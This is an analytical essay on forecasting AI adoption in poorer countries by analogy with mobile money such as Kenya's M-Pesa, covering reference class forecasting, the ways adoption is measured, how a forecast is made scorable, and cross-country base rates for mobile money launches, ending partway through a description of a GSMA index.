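# Mobile money as a reference class for forecasting AI adoption where infrastructure is limited

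## Mobile money, leapfrogging and forecasting from past cases

Mobile money is a payment service that runs over mobile phones. People without bank accounts can use it because ordinary shops exchange their cash for electronic money and back. Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, launched the best-known example, M-Pesa, in March 2007. Within three years, most Kenyan households had at least one member who used it.

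Officials and forecasters have since treated M-Pesa as evidence about other technologies, lately including artificial intelligence. They reason that if a country with few banks could adopt phone payments that fast, countries short of electricity, internet connections and trained people might adopt AI just as fast. Judging that forecast requires knowing how mobile money works and how to reason from a past case to a new one.

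### A single transfer

Suppose a building worker in Nairobi wants to send $100 to his mother in a village in western Kenya. The fees below come from *Mobile Money* (Jack and Suri, 2011), which describes how the service worked and what it charged in its first years.

He first needs an account, which requires a Safaricom SIM card and an official identity document, usually the national identity card. A bank would have asked for more documents. He then goes to an agent, a shopkeeper or other person who earns a commission by taking in and paying out cash for the service. He gives her a little more than $100 in cash, and she transfers the same amount of electronic value from her phone to his account. The deposit is free. She must already hold that electronic value, which she buys from Safaricom or from customers who are withdrawing cash, and she needs cash on hand to pay those customers. Her combined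 stock of cash and electronic value is called her float.

Now he opens the M-Pesa menu, which Safaricom put on the SIM card so that it works on a basic phone without an internet connection. He chooses to send money and enters his mother's number, the amount and his PIN, and the phone sends the order by text message. Safaricom takes $100 and a flat fee of about 40 cents from his account and adds $100 to his mother's. When she wants cash, she goes to a nearby agent, transfers the electronic value to the agent's phone and gets notes in return, less a fee of about $1. The family has paid roughly $1.40 to move $100 across the country. Safaricom also set a tariff for sending money to unregistered people, so a son could start using the service before anyone at home had signed up.

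The agent in Nairobi now has more cash and less electronic value, and the agent in the village has the reverse, but no banknotes have moved between them. Whenever Safaricom issues new electronic value in exchange for cash, it deposits the cash in what it calls a trust account, so the electronic value is matched by money in a bank. In the early years, it kept all of this money at the Commercial Bank of Africa. A transfer between two customers changes who has a claim on that money but not the total in the bank.

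M-Pesa in this form paid no interest and made no loans, but it still carried banking risk. Jack and Suri pointed out that the banks treated the trust accounts like any other current account, with no special reserves behind them. If Kenyans lost faith in the banks, they might rush to cash out of M-Pesa, and the withdrawals would weaken the banks that held its money. The Philippines had dealt with the same danger by requiring a 100 percent reserve against such balances.

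### Why Kenya had a use for it in 2007

Only 18.9 percent of Kenyan adults used a bank account or an insurance product in 2006. Bank branches were few and mostly in towns. Many people who earned wages in the cities sent money to their families in the countryside, who lived partly on it. The formal ways to send money included the post office's transfer service and Western Union. Safaricom expected these remittances to make up most of M-Pesa's traffic at first, and people commonly used it to pay electricity bills and taxi fares only later.

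Mobile phones, by contrast, were common. Kenya had nearly 17 million mobile subscriptions by 2008, against about 250,000 landlines. That was equivalent to 83 percent of the population aged 15 and over, though some people had two subscriptions to take advantage of different tariffs. Safaricom held close to 80 percent of the market, so sender and recipient were usually on the same network.

Customers had also invented a rough version of the service. Phone companies let people transfer prepaid calling credit to other users, who could sell it to a local broker for cash. Jack and Suri describe M-Pesa, which Safaricom launched after a pilot with money from aid donors, as a formal version of this practice. The demand was therefore visible before the product existed. This is rarer than it sounds, and a forecaster should look for it in any technology expected to follow the same path.

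In the first large household survey, people with and without bank accounts had taken up M-Pesa in roughly equal proportions, so the familiar story that it served people the banks had ignored is only partly right. M-Pesa also did not displace the older system. In the year to September 2008, large transfers between Kenyan banks came to nearly 700 times the daily value that went through M-Pesa, and the average M-Pesa payment was about half the size of the average cash-machine transaction. M-Pesa's advantage was in moving small sums over long distances, which it did much better than anything before it.

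### What Kenyans skipped, and what they did not

Leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first building the older one that richer countries used. Many writers use the word more loosely. *Leapfrogging* (ISS African Futures), from the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, applies it to almost any case in which latecomers copy an innovation, and even to the American shale gas boom. Its account of telephones fits the strict definition better. In 2000, Nigeria had about 122 million people and some 553,000 fixed lines, fewer than one for every 200 people. The number of fixed lines has roughly doubled since but remains very small, while mobile subscriptions have risen to 91 per 100 people.

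The institute argues that a country finds it hard to abandon an elaborate network of wires and buildings it has already paid for, because companies, officials and customers all have reasons to keep it in use. A country without such a network doesn't face this obstacle. Even so, the institute calls the jump over landlines partial, because businesses generally still need fibre and other broadband lines, and Africa remains far behind in those.

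M-Pesa was partial in a different respect. Its customers skipped technologies such as the branch, the cheque book and the plastic card, but still relied on the institutions around them. Safaricom kept customers' money in commercial banks and required every agent to have a bank account. Later it brought in bank branches as wholesalers, which traded cash and electronic value with the agents. It identified customers by a state-issued card, and the central bank allowed it to operate. Nearly 2,000 Safaricom towers carried the messages. Kenya had banks, registries and regulators, and Safaricom connected them to people who lived a long way from a branch. People who cite Kenya to show that a poor country can do without these institutions have therefore misread the case.

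The distinction matters for any forecast by analogy. The absence of an old technology can speed up the arrival of a new one, for the reasons the institute gives. There is no similar reason to think that the absence of an institution helps, and it will hold back any new service that depends on that institution.

### Forecasting from a reference class

One striking success is a weak basis for a forecast, however well one understands it. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) explained why in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the American defence research agency. They distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, while the number of copies that novels of that kind usually sell is distributional. People rely heavily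 on singular information, even when it is thin, and neglect the distribution.

Kahneman and Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and planners who think through their own project step by step tend to miss this. Kahneman and Tversky called such thinking the internal approach and recommended an external one, in which the planner asks how long similar projects usually take. Later writers call these the inside view and the outside view.

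Kahneman recalled in McKinsey Quarterly that he had seen the difference himself while working with a team on a book. He asked a colleague, Seymour, how similar teams had fared. Seymour said that about 40 percent had failed and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Seymour had known this all along, but it had played no part in how the team judged its own prospects.

The set of past cases is the reference class, and the share of them that had a given outcome is the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky laid out five steps for using them, with a publisher's forecast as the example:

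1. Choose a reference class for which the outcomes are known or can be estimated. The publisher takes books in the same category.
2. Estimate the distribution of outcomes in the class. These books sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the particulars of the case. The publisher likes the manuscript and guesses 12,000.
4. Estimate how well such guesses predict outcomes. Shown two manuscripts, the publisher expects to pick the better seller 80 percent of the time. Twice 0.8, minus 1, gives 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect foresight.
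5. Move the guess towards the class average accordingly: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

A publisher with perfect foresight could keep the forecast of 12,000, but one who could do no better than chance would have to forecast 4,000 for every book, however good it seemed.

The range around the forecast needs correcting too. When people give a range they are 98 percent sure of, the true value should fall outside it 2 percent of the time. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, it typically fell outside more than 25 percent of the time. To correct for this, they multiply the spread of the whole class by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ (rho) is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. If the publisher's 0.6 serves as a rough value for ρ, the multiplier is 0.8, so someone who knows the book fairly well should give a range only a fifth narrower than the range for books in general.

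Dan Lovallo and Kahneman introduced the idea to business executives in 2003. In a passage that Collins quotes in *The outside view*, they tell planners to find a class of comparable past ventures and place their own at a suitable point among the outcomes, and they concede that picking the class "involves both art and science". In *Delusions of Success* (2003), a comment on their article, Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, objected that some forecasts are wrong because people deliberately distort them to get a venture started. The outside view helps against this as well, since past results are harder to manipulate than a story about the future. Flyvbjerg presented the method as reference class forecasting in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006). By then, the American Planning Association had already encouraged planners to use it alongside traditional methods.

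The method has respected origins but less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically. Decades later, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues still see open questions about its validity and limits in *Reference class forecasting*. The method is also mainly used in construction and project planning, where past cases are plentiful and share a unit of measurement. The spread of a new technology through a country is a less clearly defined event. For such cases, Kahneman and Tversky suggested changing the quantity being compared. For example, the percentage by which projects overrun their budgets is easier to compare across industries than development costs are. Similarly, a payment service and a chatbot have little in common as products, but a forecaster can compare the share of adults who use each one five years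 after launch.

### One case, many classes

The first step, choosing a reference class, is the hardest. Any case belongs to many classes, and their base rates can be very different. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The publisher could compare the new book with others by the same author, with others on the same topic, or with hardcover novels in general. Kahneman and Tversky describe the choice as a trade-off. A broad class gives a more reliable estimate of the distribution but includes cases that are hardly comparable. A narrow class resembles the new case more closely, but it has few members, and the new outcome may well fall outside the range of theirs.

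The choice of reference class can change the forecast a lot. Suppose the author's earlier books sold 9,000 copies on average. With that class and the same guess of 12,000, the forecast is 10,800 instead of 8,800. If the publisher is also a poor judge and scores 0.2 instead of 0.6, the two classes give 9,600 and 5,600, so the gap between them doubles from 2,000 to 4,000. The forecast depends more on which past cases are in the class when the forecaster knows little about the case itself, as is usual with a new technology.

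An AI tool that advises African farmers by phone resembles mobile phones in how it reaches them, but it also resembles improved seed and fertiliser, because it helps only if farmers change how they farm. These technologies spread at very different speeds. Mobile phone penetration in Africa rose from 7 percent to about 32 percent in the four years to 2008. Improved seed and fertiliser also promised large benefits to poor households, but over a much longer period they spread so slowly that Jack and Suri call the record frustratingly weak. M-Pesa alone is a risky reference class, because choosing it for its fame means choosing it for its outcome. Similar services in Tanzania and South Africa had reached far less of their markets at the time.

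### The claim, and the doubt about it

The argument here is that AI will spread in poor countries as mobile money did, because most people there already have a phone or can borrow one and so need no new device. Doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce, as bank branches were in Kenya, so an adequate substitute on a phone would meet a real need and face few established competitors. If this is right, use should climb steeply within a few years of launch, well before these countries have the power supply, broadband and schooling that richer countries had when they adopted AI.

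According to Reuters' *IMF chief urges developing nations to accelerate AI adoption*, Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund, likened leapfrogging with AI to developing countries' earlier success with mobile payments, and said that they must expand their electricity supply to manage it. That is a large requirement, since 600 million people in Africa alone have no electricity, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2025). Low-income countries also rank last among the 174 countries in the Fund's index of readiness for AI.

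Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank and a former head of Mastercard, is less convinced that developing countries can leapfrog into AI as Africa did into mobile money. Asked about this in October 2025, he said, "I'm not certain that is completely clear to me", according to Mohamed Shareef, a former minister in the Maldives, in GovInsider's *Everyone is betting on leapfrogging AI*. Harris (2025) reported the same doubt that week in *World Bank Chief ‘Not Certain’ Developing Nations Can Leapfrog With AI*. Gawel (2025) gives his reasons more fully in *For World Bank President Ajay Banga, all roads lead to jobs*, which covers a public meeting in Washington on 13 October. Banga said there that "Big AI", by which he meant systems such as ChatGPT, needs a lot of computing power, electricity and data, and many people who know how to use it all. He implied that few emerging markets have all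 four.

This is a weaker argument against people using AI than it seems, because computing power, bulk electricity and data are chiefly the concern of whoever builds and runs a large model. A farmer who asks a chatbot a question uses somebody else's computers, much as an M-Pesa customer relied on Safaricom's. But Banga's point about people who know how to use the technology applies to the farmer too, and she still needs a charged phone and a signal.

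Banga was hopeful about what he called "small AI", such as a farmer in a cooperative pointing a phone at a diseased crop to learn which $3 insecticide will treat it. Wasif (2025), in *World Bank/IMF Annual Meetings*, gives another example from the same meeting, a rural nurse who identifies a rash with an app. The Bank has since moved further towards this view. In the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), its chief economist, Indermit Gill, calls AI a lifeline for these economies and says they can benefit without large models or big data centres. Banga's doubt is mostly about countries building large AI systems, while Gill's optimism is mostly about people using small ones. Mobile money is therefore a plausible past case for forecasting how people will adopt small AI, but a poor one for forecasting national efforts to build large systems.

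## Stating what is forecast: sign-ups, regular use and depth of use

Whether Gill or Banga turns out to be right about AI in poor countries depends partly on what they would count as adoption. One farmer might sign up for a chatbot and never return to it, another might ask it a question once a season, and a third might consult it before every purchase of seed. All three have adopted AI in some sense, and nobody can show that a forecast was wrong if it doesn't specify which sense it means. The figures on mobile money are ambiguous in the same way, and they go back far enough to show how much this matters.

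### Registered accounts and working accounts

The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, surveys mobile money companies every year and fills the gaps with estimates. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026) puts the number of registered accounts in 2025 at 2.3 billion. Customers used 894 million of these at least once in 90 days, and 593 million at least once in 30 days. The activity rate, the share of registered accounts used in the preceding month, was 25.7 percent. A forecast of 2 billion "mobile money users" by 2025 would have come true if it was judged by registered accounts, but would have been more than three times too high if it was judged by accounts used monthly.

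This gap has hardly narrowed, so new customers who haven't yet got into the habit of using their accounts can't explain much of it. The monthly activity rate rose by only 2.5 percentage points between 2016 and 2025, and the 90-day rate by 5.1. In both years, about three in four accounts went unused in a given month.

Sign-ups can also mislead about where people use a service regularly. East Africa and West Africa have similar numbers of registered accounts, at 537 million and 517 million. But East Africans use 193 million of theirs each month, or about 36 percent, while West Africans use 104 million, or about 20 percent.

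The activity rate counts someone who pays one electricity bill a month the same as a shopkeeper who takes payments all day. Depth of use therefore needs its own measure, and a simple one is transactions per active account. A forecast of the activity rate would not reliably show which regions will use mobile money most heavily. In Storchi's figures, Latin America and the Caribbean has the highest activity rate of any region, 31.9 percent, compared with 28.1 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. But its 18 million active accounts handled about 1.1 billion transactions in 2025, or roughly 61 each, while the 341 million in sub-Saharan Africa handled 92 billion, or roughly 270 each.

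Mobile money's growth rate also depends on which measure is used. In 2025, registered accounts grew by 13 percent, monthly active accounts by 15 percent, the number of transactions by 16 percent and their total value by 23 percent.

### Accounts, people and households

One customer may have mobile money accounts with two operators, just as many Kenyans in 2008 had two phone subscriptions, so nobody can tell from the companies' records how many people use mobile money. Even careful writers sometimes count accounts as people, as Storchi does in reporting the rise in monthly active accounts in 2025 as an additional 77 million people using mobile money.

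Counting people requires a survey, such as the World Bank's Global Findex, which Storchi also draws on. In 2024, almost 190 million adults in low- and middle-income countries had mobile money as their only formal financial account. That figure counts people, but it excludes mobile money users who also have a bank account, so it can't serve as a total for mobile money users either.

Adoption figures also depend on whether they count households, adults or accounts. Suppose a village has 100 households with three adults in each. In 70 of the households, one adult uses mobile money, and each of these users has two accounts. A household survey would report 70 percent adoption, a survey of adults would report 23 percent, and the companies would report 47 accounts for every 100 adults. M-Pesa's best-known early figures are for households, so comparing them with figures for individual AI users will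 make AI adoption look slow.

A forecast for a whole population can also hide differences within it. In most of the ten countries where the GSMA surveyed consumers in 2025, women with an account were less likely than men with one to have used it in the past month. A forecast about "adults" could therefore come true even if most of the adopters were men.

### Access to mobile money and the use of cash

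A more ambitious forecast would be that mobile money replaces cash, but its record there is much weaker. In December 2025, 56 percent of the money that entered mobile money accounts came in as cash, according to Storchi, and customers withdrew 76 cents in cash for every dollar of cash they deposited. Some of this cash use is part of the service's purpose. The mother in western Kenya wanted banknotes, and her son's transfer got them to her. But it also means that hundreds of millions of people can use a digital service every month and still do much of their buying and selling in cash.

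The Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *The State of Cash Dependency and Digital Financial Inclusion in Africa* (2026) examines this gap between access and behaviour. Tarek Mouganie, who runs the digital bank Affinity Africa and helped produce the report, writes that Africa's financial infrastructure reaches further than almost anywhere else's, but that cash remains "the rational choice" for street vendors, informal traders and migrant workers who send money home. He blames incentives more than technology or lack of access. He argues that small traders will stay with cash until digital payment is cheaper, more reliable and more useful for their own decisions.

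M-Pesa did not exist twenty years ago, and Africans now use 347 million mobile money accounts every month. Mouganie, who has a product to sell, therefore overstates his case when he writes that most Africans' position in the financial system is not meaningfully different from twenty years ago. His narrower point, that access and regular use can both be high while a new service replaces very little, is sound and also applies to AI. A nurse may use a chatbot on her phone every week but still telephone a doctor whenever a decision matters.

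### How Microsoft estimates AI use

Mobile money companies keep a record of every account. Nobody has an equivalent record for AI, because people use chatbots from many competing companies. The series that most writers quote comes from Microsoft, which estimates the AI user share: the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a stated period. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the calculation, which covers 147 economies. In outline, it is a product of three terms:

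AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

In practice, it takes four steps:

1. Microsoft looks at Windows computers whose users have agreed to share diagnostic data, and finds the share of users who visit known AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and its own Copilot. It leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in the month. Where unusually few people share their data, as in parts of Europe, it mixes the country's figure with the world average. A country with half the average rate of data sharing gets half its own figure and half the world's.
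2. It estimates how many PCs and tablets there are per working-age person and converts this into a factor that starts at 0.1 for the country with the fewest. Multiplying by this factor gives the share of people who use AI on a computer.
3. It multiplies that share by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, which comes from the analytics company StatCounter, to estimate the share who use AI on a phone. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, Microsoft uses the regional average instead.
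4. It adds the two shares and subtracts their product, so as not to count people twice if they use both.

Suppose that 20 percent of Windows users in a country use AI and the device factor is 0.2. The computer share is then 4 percent. If mobile traffic is twice desktop traffic, the phone share is 8 percent, and the total is 4 + 8 − 0.32, or about 11.7 percent. About two-thirds of this estimate comes from phones, which Microsoft did not observe. It assumed that people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same way as the rest of their web use, which Misra and colleagues acknowledge is hard to check.

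This approximation is tolerable for most purposes, but it makes the best available series poorly suited to detecting leapfrogging. People who expect AI to follow mobile money expect it to reach people who have a phone and have never owned a computer. If a million such people began asking a chatbot for farming advice next year, data from Windows computers would not include them. The estimate would rise only if computer users also took up AI, or if the country's general web traffic shifted towards phones.

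The device factor can push the estimate the other way. Because the scale starts at 0.1, the country with the fewest computers gets that value however few it has. If it had two devices per 100 people, the formula would treat it as if it had ten, and the estimate would be five times what the device count supports. Misra and colleagues added the floor because estimates for such countries would otherwise look unrealistically low. That may well be right, but it makes the estimates for places with the least infrastructure depend heavily on an assumption.

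Misra and colleagues report an often-cited rank correlation of 0.83 between AI user share and GDP per head, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Part of this correlation comes from the formula itself, because the formula includes the number of computers and richer countries have more of them. The rest may reflect real differences in use, but 0.83 overstates the independent evidence for a link between income and AI use.

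The samples for Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda were too small to meet Microsoft's thresholds for separate estimates, so the company pooled these countries into one East African region. Forecasters therefore cannot use this series to score a forecast about Tanzania alone, even though its experience with mobile money makes it an obvious country to ask about.

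The series is more reliable for changes than for levels. The adjustments for devices and phones don't affect the trend among the Windows users whom Microsoft observes, so a steady rise probably means that more of them are using AI. A forecaster should still check what period the figures cover, because the definition refers to use "during the reported period", now a quarter, while one of Microsoft's charts describes its figures as a three-month average. More people use AI at some point in a quarter than in a typical month. For mobile money, the quarterly count is 894 million accounts and the monthly count is 593 million, so the quarterly count is about 50% higher.

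### Other ways of counting AI use

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes a usage index that compares a country's share of all Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. A country with 2 percent of that population and 0.5 percent of the use scores 0.25, and a score of 1 means that use is in proportion to population. The index measures the amount of use, so it is closer to GSMA's count of transactions than to its count of accounts, and a few thousand busy programmers can raise it substantially. It covers only one company's product, and it is relative, so a country's score can fall while its use grows. If use doubled in the country with a score of 0.25 while it tripled worldwide, the score would fall to about 0.17, even though a forecast that AI would spread in that country would be right.

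The World Bank has used website traffic data to estimate the share of internet users who use generative AI. Misra and colleagues object that this leaves out the roughly one-third of the world's people who have no reliable internet access. The objection matters most in the poorest countries, where only 27 percent of people are online. If 10 percent of internet users in such a country used AI, they would make up 2.7 percent of the population. Both figures are useful, but a forecaster has to choose one and use it throughout.

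Surveys avoid these adjustments by asking people directly, but they are rare and ask slightly different questions. Misra and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 23 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT, and say comparable surveys are scarce outside the United States. Their own estimate for the United States in the first half of 2025 was 26.3 percent. The two figures are close but not directly comparable, because Pew asked adults of all ages whether they had ever used one product, while Microsoft estimated the share of people under 65 who had recently used any such product.

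The number of people who have ever used AI, like the number of registered mobile money accounts, is a poor measure for a forecast. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* counts more than 1.2 billion people who have used AI tools, and that total could not fall even if most of them had tried a chatbot once and given it up.

Surveys of companies produce the highest figures. The consulting firm McKinsey found that 78 percent of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2024, up from 55 percent a year earlier. One department is enough for a company to count, just as one member is enough for a household, so the figure is a poor measure of how many employees use AI. In poor countries, a sample of established companies also omits a large part of the economy, including the street vendors and informal traders whom Mouganie describes.

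None of these measures captures depth of AI use well. Programming is a partial exception, because GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers store their code, records how often they upload changes. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports 380 million uploads between January and March 2026, up 78 percent from 213 million a year earlier, while the share of people using AI grew far more slowly. Coding tools have probably deepened programmers' use of AI much faster than chatbots have gained new users. The effect of AI use on output and incomes is a separate matter, and the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* warns that countries differ sharply in how well they turn access into productivity.

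### The figures for richer and poorer countries

Microsoft divides the world into a Global North of wealthy industrial countries and a Global South that includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. It published half-yearly figures for 2025 in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and then moved to quarterly editions. It released the latest edition, for the second quarter of 2026, on 21 September. The main results from that edition, which complete the table, come from a report by the Thai news service RYT9 (2026).

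| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 |

Microsoft emphasises the widening gap, and wrote that adoption in the first quarter of 2026 was growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South. This is true in percentage points, since the North gained 2.8 and the South 1.3. Relative to where each group started, the North grew by about 11 percent and the South by about 9 percent. Over the whole period in the table, the North's share rose by 26 percent and the South's by 24 percent. The gap in points is therefore widening, but the North's share has stayed at about 1.75 to 1.8 times the South's. Forecasters reading the same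 table may disagree about whether poor countries are "falling behind" because they use different measures.

Neither reading offers much support for leapfrogging so far. If AI were spreading in the South as phone payments did in Kenya, AI use there should be growing faster than in the North relative to its starting level, and it isn't clearly doing so. Because the series can detect little AI use on phones, this is only moderate evidence against leapfrogging, and a good survey of phone users could overturn it.

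The averages also cover a wide range. South Africa's share rose from 21.1 percent in the second half of 2025 to 23.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online, a South African technology site. That was slightly above Japan's 22.5 percent and nearly double Thailand's 12.4 percent. In some of the least developed countries of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, the share in 2025 was below 10 percent. In Microsoft's Global South, 88.9 percent of people have access to electricity, so the group as a whole poorly represents places where infrastructure is limited.

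### Rewriting a forecast so that it can be scored

The forecast "AI will spread through the developing world as fast as mobile money did" is too vague to be proved wrong. It has no date, and "the developing world" could mean the Global South as Microsoft defines it or only the poorest countries. "Spread" could refer to downloads, monthly users or the amount of work people do with AI. "As fast as mobile money" is also ambiguous, because registered and active accounts grew at different rates.

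Here is a version that somebody could score:

> There is a 30 percent chance that Microsoft's first published figure for the Global South's AI user share in the second quarter of 2028 will be 25.0 percent or higher.

The sentence specifies the measure, population, date, data source, threshold and probability. The 30 percent probability is only a placeholder, but the 25 percent threshold is more deliberate, because a question is worth asking only if the answer is in doubt. The South's share rose by 3.1 points from the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Reaching 25 percent two years later would require a further rise of 8.8 points, a clear but not absurd acceleration.

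The forecast needs to be settled by Microsoft's own first figure because existing reports disagree. The Thai report from RYT9 gives the United Arab Emirates' share in the second quarter of 2026 as 73.3 percent. The Chinese site 凤凰网, in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives 70.1 percent for the same quarter, which is the figure Microsoft had published for the previous quarter. A forecast that the share would exceed 72 percent would be judged correct using the Thai report but wrong using the Chinese one. The Chinese headline also describes the rise in the world's share from 17.8 to 18.8 percent as growth of 1 percent, when it was 1 percentage point, or nearly 6 percent. Anyone forecasting "10 percent growth" therefore needs to specify whether they mean percentage points or growth relative to the earlier share.

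Publishers also revise their figures. The GSMA recently audited its list of mobile money services and found it had slightly undercounted them in earlier years. Microsoft says it is still refining how it measures AI use. A forecaster should therefore keep a dated copy of the data. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) republishes Microsoft's series and has an archived version from 8 June 2026. Forecasters should also say in advance what happens if the series ends or the method changes. One reasonable rule is to cancel the forecast if Microsoft publishes no figure within a year of the quarter's end, or if it changes the formula without recalculating the older figures.

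Once the figure is out, the usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave the South a 30 percent chance of reaching 25 percent scores 0.49 if it does and 0.09 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25. A single score proves little, since events given a sensible 30 percent chance should still happen about three times in ten. The average over several dozen questions distinguishes forecasters who are knowledgeable from those who only sound confident.

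This version still has the weakness of its source, which over-represents well-connected people and has no data from phones. A forecaster interested in places with little infrastructure would do better with a narrower question, such as whether, in a nationally representative survey in 2028, at least 15 percent of Ugandans aged 15 and over will report using an AI chatbot on any device in the past 30 days. This would count people, including those who have never owned a computer, over the same 30-day window as the GSMA's activity rate, but someone would have to pay for the survey.

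## Choosing the past cases: M-Pesa or every mobile money launch

To replace the 30 percent placeholder in the Microsoft question with a number based on mobile money, a forecaster has to decide which launches to count. Rapid adoption looks close to certain if M-Pesa in Kenya is the only past case, but most countries where a company launched mobile money fell well short of Kenya, so counting them all lowers the estimate.

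### How M-Pesa became the standard case

Smart Money, a mobile money service, started in the Philippines in 2001, before M-Pesa. GSMA's *Searching for mobile money's centre of gravity*, which weights each country by its share of accounts, places the industry's midpoint in the Philippines until 2004. Anyone forecasting from the leading example in 2006 would have used the Philippines and expected slow growth.

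Kenya replaced it as the example because M-Pesa grew faster. In just over two years, M-Pesa had 7 million subscribers, more than a third of Kenyans aged 15 and over, according to *Seeking Fertile Grounds for Mobile Money* (Heyer and Mas, 2009). Companies all over the world rushed to copy it. Heyer and Mas cite a count of 120 launches and a forecast by the consultancy Edgar, Dunn & Co that 615 million mobile wallets would be in use by 2011. In 2025, the GSMA still counted only 593 million accounts in monthly use. The consultants may have included wallets in rich countries, which the GSMA mostly leaves out, but they still seem to have expected other countries to repeat Kenya's experience much sooner than they did.

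Heyer and Mas reported that people in the industry were already asking whether Kenya was a fluke. They thought several conditions had favoured M-Pesa there, including strong demand for sending money home, poor alternatives, a supportive regulator and a dominant phone company. Many countries had some of these, but according to a summary of their paper, Kenya's combination may be "fairly unique".

M-Pesa shows that very fast adoption is possible in a poor country, which few people expected before 2007, but it doesn't show how often this happens. If a hundred countries launched a service, the most successful launch would look spectacular and attract officials and journalists whether the service had caught on in five countries or fifty.

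Kenya also looks unusual beside older payment systems. Evans and Pirchio (2015) point out in *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite in Some Developing Countries* that Diners Club started the modern payment card industry in 1950, but seven years later hardly anyone except well-off travellers used cards, and nearly all of its imitators had failed. They conclude that Kenya is not a sound benchmark for judging mobile money in other countries.

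### Evans and Pirchio's 22 countries

Evans and Pirchio treat mobile money as a platform whose senders, receivers and agents all need one another. A few people try any new platform early, out of curiosity or because they particularly need it. If others soon follow, the early users stay because they can pay more people. If growth is slow, they lose interest and leave, which makes the platform less useful to anyone who might have joined later.

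A platform reaches critical mass when it gains participants significantly faster than it loses them. Ignition is the explosive growth that typically starts at that point. To find when ignition began, Evans and Pirchio plotted each country's use of mobile money from the first launch there and looked for the month when the curve turned sharply upwards. They preferred to plot transactions or active users, but for most countries they had to use registered accounts, which they call a poor substitute. Some of the ignitions they identified may therefore have been surges in sign-ups rather than in use.

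They then sorted the countries by judgement, using whatever data they could find on registered users, active users and the value of transactions relative to GDP. A range in the table means they could not date the ignition more precisely.

| Group | Countries, with months to ignition or months without it | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth (8) | Zimbabwe 2, Uganda 10, Kenya 11, Somaliland 13–15, Bangladesh 13–26, Rwanda 29–35, Tanzania 36–48, Côte d'Ivoire 45 | 17 months to ignition |
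| Slow growth (3) | Ghana 0–25, Philippines 0–31, Pakistan 36–48 | 16 months to ignition |
| Failed (8) | Mexico 36, Haiti 47, Nigeria 47, Madagascar 54, Burkina Faso 72, India 86, Indonesia 86, South Africa 122 | 63 months without ignition |
| Too early to tell (2) | Sri Lanka 31, Democratic Republic of the Congo 35 | |
| No basis for a verdict (1) | Paraguay | |

Many of these verdicts are hard to dispute. After six years, mobile money transactions in Kenya equaled 49 percent of GDP. After eight years, only 0.3 percent of phone users in South Africa were active customers.

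Some other classifications are less certain. Evans and Pirchio class Bangladesh as rapid although its transactions came to only 1 percent of GDP after two years, and Pakistan as slow although its transactions came to 5.1 percent after four. For Burkina Faso, they had little more than one provider's total of 60,000 registered users after two years. They found no information on how a second provider had done, and took this as a bad sign because companies tend to publicise good news.

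The starting date also affects how a country is classified. Sri Lankan banks had offered mobile money since 2007 without much success, but Evans and Pirchio counted from 2012, when a phone company entered the market. They therefore classified Sri Lanka as "too early to tell", whereas counting from 2007 could have made it a ninth failure.

A more basic limitation is that they picked the 22 countries, after a preliminary look at the evidence, to include roughly equal numbers of successes and failures. This is a sensible way to study causes, and it led them to blame heavy regulation for most of the failures and to notice that successful countries had far more agents. But the share of successes in the sample, 8 in 22 or 36 percent, is not the chance that mobile money takes off in a country, just as a medical study that compares a hundred patients with a hundred healthy people does not show that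 half the population is ill.

### A base rate with a stated threshold

A usable base rate needs a list of countries that nobody picked for their results, and a definition of success fixed before the counting starts. The GSMA's Mobile Money Prevalence Index comes close to providing both. Andersson-Manjang (2021), in *The Mobile Money Prevalence Index (MMPI)*, defines it as the cube root of three numbers multiplied together:

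index = ∛(adoption × activity × access)

- Adoption is the number of accounts used in the past 90 days divided by the number of adults, with a maximum of 1.
- Activity is the natural logarithm of active accounts divided by the natural logarithm of registered accounts.
- Access is the natural logarithm of active agents per 100,000 adults divided by the natural logarithm of 3,000, a figure based on the densest agent networks.

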